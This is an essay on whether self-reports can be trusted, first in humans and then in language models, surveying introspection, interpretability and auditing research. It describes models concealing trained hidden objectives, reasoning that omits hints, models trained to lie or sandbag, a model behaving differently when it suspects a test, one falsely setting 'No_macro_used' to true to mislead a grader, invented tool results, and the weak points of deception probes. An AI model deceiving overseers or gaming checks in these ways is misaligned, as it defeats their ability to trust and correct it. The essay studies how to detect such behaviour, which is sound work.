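In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed him two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he answered using the left half, which had not seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

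These experimenters could catch the mistake without examining anyone's brain. They had arranged the stockings, swapped the photographs and chosen the pictures, so they knew things about the causes that the participants didn't.

### Could a brain reading overrule a sincere report?

It seems much harder to correct someone who says "I'm in pain" or "I'm thinking about my sister". In *Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental* (1970), the philosopher Richard Rorty called the belief behind such a report incorrigible if no accepted procedure would make it rational to reject the belief while granting that the person sincerely holds it. Incorrigibility in this sense describes how other people treat what someone says, and doesn't require that person to have perfect insight into their own mind. Rorty thought this treatment could change.

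If a brain scanner agreed with people's reports of pain almost every time, and in the few exceptions predicted their behaviour better than their words did, others might reasonably start to trust the scanner over the reports. Rorty held that thoughts and sensations count as mental because people's reports of them are incorrigible, so he thought such a change would threaten the whole category of the mental. Someone can accept that scanner readings could justify overruling a report of pain without accepting that minds would then not exist.

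If people trust a brain decoder because its output has matched what volunteers report, it isn't necessarily contradictory to use it later to correct a report. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold, and now a shivering patient will believe a thermometer that shows a fever. But thermometer readings also match one another and fit physical laws that nobody could have worked out by touch. Brain decoders don't have comparable support yet, so if one produced a picture that a volunteer denied imagining, most people would still believe the volunteer.

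### Claude's account of how it adds

When a language model's account of its own reasoning conflicts with measurements of its internal activity, researchers already trust the measurements. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total, and another works out the last digit exactly. An estimate of around 92 and a last digit of 5, for example, give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

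Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to work out its own method of doing it. If so, Claude resembles Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who explained themselves as anyone else might have explained them.

The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such paths through a substitute network with 30 million features, which imitates the original imperfectly. They then changed groups of features in the original to test the results. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Claude described a series of steps, whereas the researchers found paths running in parallel, although a defender of Claude could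 argue that the estimate has to put the total in the nineties rather than the eighties, which is what carrying the 1 does on paper.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is partly a report of how the model reached its answer and partly the process of reaching it, since the model uses what it has written to produce what comes next.

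Anthropic compared some of this written reasoning with the model's internal features. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method misses a lot.

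A simpler test uses only a model's answers and written reasoning, not its internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. Models followed the pattern on new questions.

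If something is missing from a model's reasoning, a reader can't conclude that it played no part in the answer. Still, leaving out a hint isn't lying about it, and people leave things out too. Both models in the 2025 test are now old, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### Injecting a thought and asking about it

In all these cases, researchers had to work out what was happening inside the model before they could judge its account. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this by creating the internal state himself. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded Claude's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added this vector, at a chosen strength, to the model's activations during a different conversation. In the prompt, he told Claude that researchers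 could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Another model scored the answers, counting a hit only when an answer was coherent and claimed to detect an injection before naming the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. False alarms matter as much as hits, because a model that always claimed to detect an injection would never miss one, but its answers would not show whether an injection had occurred.

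Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than from the state directly causing the model to output a word. If researchers stimulate a model until it is bound to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it meets the first two conditions without having recognised anything. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last condition. He asked whether Claude noticed a thought because saying "bread" would not be enough to show that Claude met that condition.

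To test whether the injection just made Claude more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Claude didn't say yes more often. Claude might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. But it still detected 18 per cent of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

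When the concept "ocean" was injected, the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its output, but its report was wrong. Even correct answers often included details nobody could check, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments looks a lot like choice blindness. He replaced Claude's reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as a report of an intention should, but Claude's explanation was false.

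### From the injection to the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce these reports, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of features they call gates pushes the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates.

To test whether the model's answer depends on the main gates, researchers returned the gates to their normal levels during injections, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also copied the gates' levels from runs with an injection into runs without one, and the model then falsely reported an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Its answer apparently does depend on the gates, and researchers can make it give false testimony by changing them.

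Naming an injected concept relies on largely different mechanisms from noticing the injection, and these are in later layers. Naming is easier to explain, because adding a vector for "bread" near the end of the network can directly cause the model to output the word "bread".

What the model says also depends on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether there was one or not. In another model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues also removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. In tests with a weaker injection than in the main ones, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models learn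 to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. If so, Gemma gave some of its "No" answers because it had learned to deny having thoughts, not because it had failed to detect one.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the test in which three smaller models had to say which of ten words had been altered, or answer "none". On average they found the right word 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. One or two attention heads in a late layer helped select the word. When the researchers injected a concept at one word and redirected these heads to another, the models most often named the second word.

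Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's answers with a probe's. They gave Olmo 3 32B nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and altered the activations for one of them. Early in training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time and the probe 99.1 per cent.

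The task may be easy enough to do without much self-knowledge. In an untrained network with random weights, a probe still found the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The alteration leaves a trace that later layers can easily detect, so a model could learn to report it without any wider access to its own states. The result was also fragile, as the fully trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues altered activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

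### Noticing that something is odd

A model might detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess from the other model, Llama 3.1 405B.

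The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which suggests that the models couldn't even partly make it out. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may correctly sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. The false claims weren't limited to concepts. At one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, though it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often.

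*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether models detect changes to their activations at all. It adds trials that leave the activations unchanged but use a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections. Giving them a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, didn't help. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

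A model could therefore give an accurate report through ordinary detection of odd features. An alarm that tracked only the size of activations might be right every time without representing its own states as states. According to the paper, introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, and accuracy alone can't establish that a model has one.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate that change into a word. They also rule out the simplest kind of anomaly detection in their own task, which is responding only to large activations. The models did worse than chance when the concepts were replaced with random vectors of the same size.

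This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection". Someone who wants to know what a state represents doesn't need to settle it, because even perfect detection of anomalies wouldn't reveal whether an anomaly was about bread or the sea. The models do sometimes name the right concept. But if they do so because the injected vector makes them more likely to say the word, the researcher could have learned the same thing by injecting the vector and asking an unrelated question. The word can be useful evidence of what the vector represents, but that evidence comes from the intervention, and the model's testimony adds little.

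Smaller models may not be able to report even the anomaly. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything in their computation had changed. A standard way to score such a test is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ turns each rate into a number of standard deviations. If H is 84 per cent and F is 16 per cent, d′ is about 2, and if the two rates are equal, d′ is 0. None of the eight models did better than chance. A probe on the same activations was right 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in another. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, its d′ was 5.15 on new ones, and it made no mistakes in 200 trials.

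One model, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same answer but was less confident when its activations had been altered, so only its confidence carried information about the change.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected state that it calls pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations where the answer formed, and after training, the model could name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points. The lack of reports doesn't show whether "pain" is the right name for the state.

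### Models trained to describe themselves

If a model has the information but doesn't report it, developers can try training it to do so. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts and then correctly named "volcano", which wasn't among its training examples.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) sought more detailed reports by training language models to answer questions about the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. Some questions asked what kind of text activates a given feature. Others asked whether the output would change if researchers replaced an activation or deleted part of the prompt, such as a hint.

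They also compared a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with other models trained on the same questions. When describing whole activations, the copy's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the activity they were supposed to predict. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.34, and Qwen3-8B, which has a different origin, scored 0.21. This suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. But the older, closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.49, so the advantage may come more from having similar internals than from being the same model.

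Other studies comparing self-knowledge with an outsider's knowledge have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

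Self-reports can also improve without any training in self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for 100 invented characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the training examples always favoured the option with the higher total:

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

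Each p is a weight and each x is the option's value for that attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose only two attributes matter, quietness with a weight of 3 and capacity with a weight of 1. A machine that scores 0.8 for quietness and 0.2 for capacity has a total of 2.6, which is higher than the 2.1 for a machine that scores 0.4 and 0.9.

The researchers used the model's choices to work out the weights it was using, then asked it in a separate conversation to state them. Partway through training, the model already chose well, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the ones it used. Later the correlation reached 0.83. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and it couldn't have read them off its earlier choices because each conversation was separate.

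Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. For every model, they measured how much each part of its added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accurate reporters therefore seem to use some of the same parts for both tasks. An inspector could use such a measure to judge whether to believe a report without knowing what the report meant, at least in a setting as narrow as this one.

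### Checking testimony by inspection

With people, we trusted the report first, and would need evidence that a brain scanner was reliable before letting its results overrule what someone said. With language models, researchers use internal evidence to check the report. Researchers judged Claude's account of addition against the paths they had traced, and Li and colleagues scored descriptions of features against labels from an existing dictionary of features. Trying to settle what a model represents by asking it is therefore circular, because the evidence that its answers are reliable comes from inspecting it.

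Checking a model's self-reports against feature labels is most circular when developers have trained the model to reproduce those labels. Suppose a dictionary labels a feature "Texas" when it really stands for large southern cities. A model trained on the dictionary may also say "Texas", but its agreement isn't independent evidence, because it learned the label from the dictionary. Training doesn't always copy such mistakes, however. By one measure, the best descriptions from Li and colleagues' models predicted the features' activity slightly better than the dictionary's labels did, with correlations of 0.456 and 0.433 respectively.

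Researchers can check some self-reports without interpreting any activations. To find out whether deleting a hint would change a model's answer, they can delete it and see. Atkinson and colleagues compared stated weights with choices. But these checks cover what a model does and what influences it, the kind of thing people are bad at reporting about themselves. If Olmo said it thought the dog on the porch was asleep, its later answers could show whether it acted accordingly, but matching the report to a particular internal state would still require a probe or an intervention.

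A model's self-report could still provide some evidence when it agrees with a probe's reading, as long as nobody trained the model to give that answer. If two sources could easily have disagreed, their agreement supports both, even if neither is very reliable alone. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some of a model's self-reports out of its training, so that they can compare those reports with probe readings.

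## Cases where the system is silent or says something else

When a model's output omits or denies a state, researchers can't use that output to check an internal reading. They need another way to know the right answer, and the simplest is to put a known state into the model themselves.

### A hidden motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective concerning reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model in 2026, describe two stages of training. The first included fake documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal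 that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the original model, and Anthropic later released an open replica based on Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone who chatted with such a model might notice the chocolate, but the single motive behind dozens of odd habits was much harder to find. Success in the early investigations depended on access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders helped automated investigators only if the autoencoders had also been trained on the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that these autoencoders served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

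They therefore trained a new sparse autoencoder on general data only, along with a natural language autoencoder. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier investigation. It could talk to the model, and its access to the two autoencoders and a search tool for the training data varied between runs. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited the biases of reward models.

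According to Anthropic, agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations across the reply, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". These phrases appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help in any combination of tools.

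The agents failed at least 85 per cent of the time, which makes them a weak safeguard, but they did find something that the model was hiding and that no other tool had revealed without the data. They also had help, since they knew from their instructions that the model was misaligned and that its behaviour had an underlying cause, which nobody would know about an ordinary model. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but probably favoured the agents with the most readable evidence.

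The verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its mention of the Oxford study might have come from its own weights. But if it drew on its weights alone, the choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much. Verbalisers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and earlier research had found reward-model features only at the earlier layer.

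Access to the right documents worked better than any reading of activations. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they mostly looked in the data from later training, where they expected to find the cause. The autoencoder did help these agents.

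### Secrets

Guesses about a secret word are easier to score than guesses about a motive. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model trained to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. The third follows instructions written in a simple code and won't reveal what they are. The training data for the first two never stated the secret, so the models had to infer it from examples.

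A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without readings from inside the secret-keeping model. Some readings listed active features from a sparse autoencoder. Others came from the "logit lens", which applies a model's final step to a middle layer to see which words rank highest there. When the secret-keeping model was answering ordinary requests, these readings usually improved the guesses. The same readings from the models before they were taught a secret didn't help with the word or the user's gender, so the useful information must have come from the secret training.

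The readings helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, and hardly at all for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. An inspector who reads a model only during refusals could therefore miss a secret that would be easy to find while the model was giving hints.

The most effective methods didn't look inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. The auditor then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the secret was the user's gender or the coded instruction. This is close to testimony, except that the model gets no chance to refuse. The method is less useful when nobody knows whether the model has a secret, because a model without one would also have to finish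 the sentence.

The internal methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study. For that draft, the researchers had trained the secret-word and user-gender models on little besides their secrets. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made the word in particular unrealistically easy to read. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Other studies of planted secrets may have the same problem, and a secret that a model picked up in ordinary training could be harder to find than any planted one.

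It is also unclear how consistently the models treated the hidden information as true. Cooney tested the gender models in situations unlike their training, where the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The model meant to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time. An auditor who read "female" from its activations would correctly identify what the researchers had planted, but the model didn't always treat it as true.

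A verbaliser might name a secret word by guessing it from hints in the conversation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four base models, one to hide "moon", one to hide "ship" and one to hide "snow". They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used a verbaliser trained only on the base model. Where the text was identical, the verbaliser's descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of tokens and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent.

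Since neither the text nor the verbaliser changed, the difference must have come from the activations. This is stronger evidence than the earlier secret-word experiments gave that a verbaliser reports more than the text or its own knowledge, and nobody had to suggest the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-keeper's, described what was left, and recovered the word for most of their models. An auditor needs a copy of the original model to use this method.

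A model may also be silent about something it represents because it can't put it into words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

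The activations seem to have contained information that Qwen couldn't use to answer a question. But they might have contained only clues, such as old-fashioned spelling, and the verbaliser might have drawn the conclusion from them. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so this kind of silence may become less common as models improve.

### Probes for deception

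A company that wants to monitor a model can't plant every secret in advance, so researchers have tried to train probes that detect deception on any subject. A common method gives a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received, using activations partway through the statement, for example at "The blue whale is the". The statement's words are the same in both cases, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

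In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe of this kind caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent. Suppose a monitor with the corrected rates checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. It will catch about 73 of them and flag 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

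These figures came from models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of doing badly on purpose at maths questions in English. The results use

balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2

so a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a median score of 0.85 for models told to lie and 0.52 for models trained to lie. Another probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", went from 0.81 to 0.65.

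The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The first was also near chance on models that were only told to keep the user's gender secret, so it couldn't detect this sort of deception even when the model hadn't been trained for it. The second scored 0.85 on those models, which suggests that training a model to lie makes its lies harder for this probe to detect.

A language model that read the hidden reasoning, where these models often discussed what they were concealing, scored 0.82. This detector had an advantage because Cooney had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Some such selection is hard to avoid. To call a false statement a lie, researchers must first know that the model believes otherwise, and a method that could establish this would already be a lie detector. Here they relied on the model's hidden reasoning to establish what it believed,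 so the test of the probes depended on a form of testimony.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many deception probes detect whether a model is following instructions. In one test, they asked the model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The probes then had to rank two answers, the correct one in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, meaning they mostly ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. The other probe did well on this test but ranked true and false answers exactly backwards in another.

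Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which the instructions demanded false answers. It made no ranking errors on the square-bracket test, and it scored 0.976 at separating true answers from false ones when the model was playing a character who denied the facts. Finding the unwanted clue therefore let them train a much better probe, though another clue that nobody has thought of could still mislead it.

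How well a probe detects deception also depends on the kind of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a standard probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.984 when the model was playing a game with instructions to lie. The same probe scored only 0.374 on a set of questions where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in results. Picking the best wording for each set of questions raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but they could pick it only after seeing the results. An inspector would have to guess in advance how a model was likely to deceive people.

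A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified claims by AI agents. At a false alarm rate of 2 per cent on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only signs of falsification in the transcripts, and couldn't show what Gemini had represented internally.

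### Tests that a model seems to recognise

In all these experiments, somebody knew, or had reason to think they knew, what the model was hiding. Anthropic had no such knowledge when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release to find out whether the model recognised safety tests as tests. If it did, it might behave better in them than in real use.

In one test, Opus learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

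To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that any of its descriptions showed awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model 97 per cent of the time.

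The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 16 per cent in a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, according to Anthropic. It was below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's website. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

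Nobody can look up whether Opus believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed three things that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure moved with them:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was generally higher for evaluations than for conversations with real users.
- **Steering.** The researchers subtracted the model's activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
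- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from somebody who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results show that the measure goes up and down when it should, but they don't turn it into an estimate of how strongly Opus suspects a test. A rate of 20 per cent means that one transcript in five contained at least one suspicious description, and this depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description had an independent chance p of being positive, the chance of flagging a transcript after reading n of them would be

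1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5 per cent, this is about 22 per cent for 50 tokens and 39 per cent for 100, although the model has not changed.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, Opus openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the measure flagged. These remarks were a small part of long replies, so randomly chosen tokens usually missed them, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

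Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that the underlying state might represent that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like an exam, and the measure would then respond to the three changes in the same way. The two coding transcripts make this more plausible, since the engineers were using Claude for real work and only the subject was evaluation. Steering doesn't answer the objection either. If researchers inject a vector made from a prompt about testing, it isn't surprising that the verbaliser mentions testing, just as a model may say "bread" after they inject "bread".

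Researchers could try to separate the two readings by comparing exam questions pasted in by real users with tests disguised as casual requests. If the measure followed the format, it would be high for the exam questions. If it followed the model's belief about its situation, it should be higher for the disguised tests, provided the disguise didn't fool the model.

Some evidence suggests that Opus uses whatever this state represents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. But Anthropic suggests that the same representations may help it recognise attempts at misuse, in which case they would also help in real use. METR (2026), an organisation that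 evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating more deeply how the model recognises tests.

### The tool that gave the wrong answer

A description may contain a loaded word, such as "deception", without showing what the model was doing, but sometimes the output makes the word easier to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in a script) after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, which fits the plainly false value of the variable. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't finish because a tool was broken. When it invented a result, descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records".

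The output was much less helpful in a case from the audit of Opus 4.6. The user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus had been told that users couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. It replied that the answer was 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

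The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still processing the problem. Its reply drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This is good independent evidence of where 491 came from, and it makes it more likely that Opus simply trusted its own arithmetic over a faulty tool.

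The graph is weaker evidence about what "deception" referred to. Opus had solved the problem correctly but left out something the user would have wanted to know, so it could have correctly represented its reply as misleading without having planned to mislead anyone. The word's absence from earlier descriptions doesn't prove there was no plan, because the descriptions in the blackmail test often missed a suspicion that Opus had stated openly a few tokens away. The researchers could edit the word out of the description and use the edited version to steer the model, as they did with "rabbit" and "reward". If Opus then told the user about the 492, the state described as "deception" had probably helped keep the tool's answer out of the original reply.
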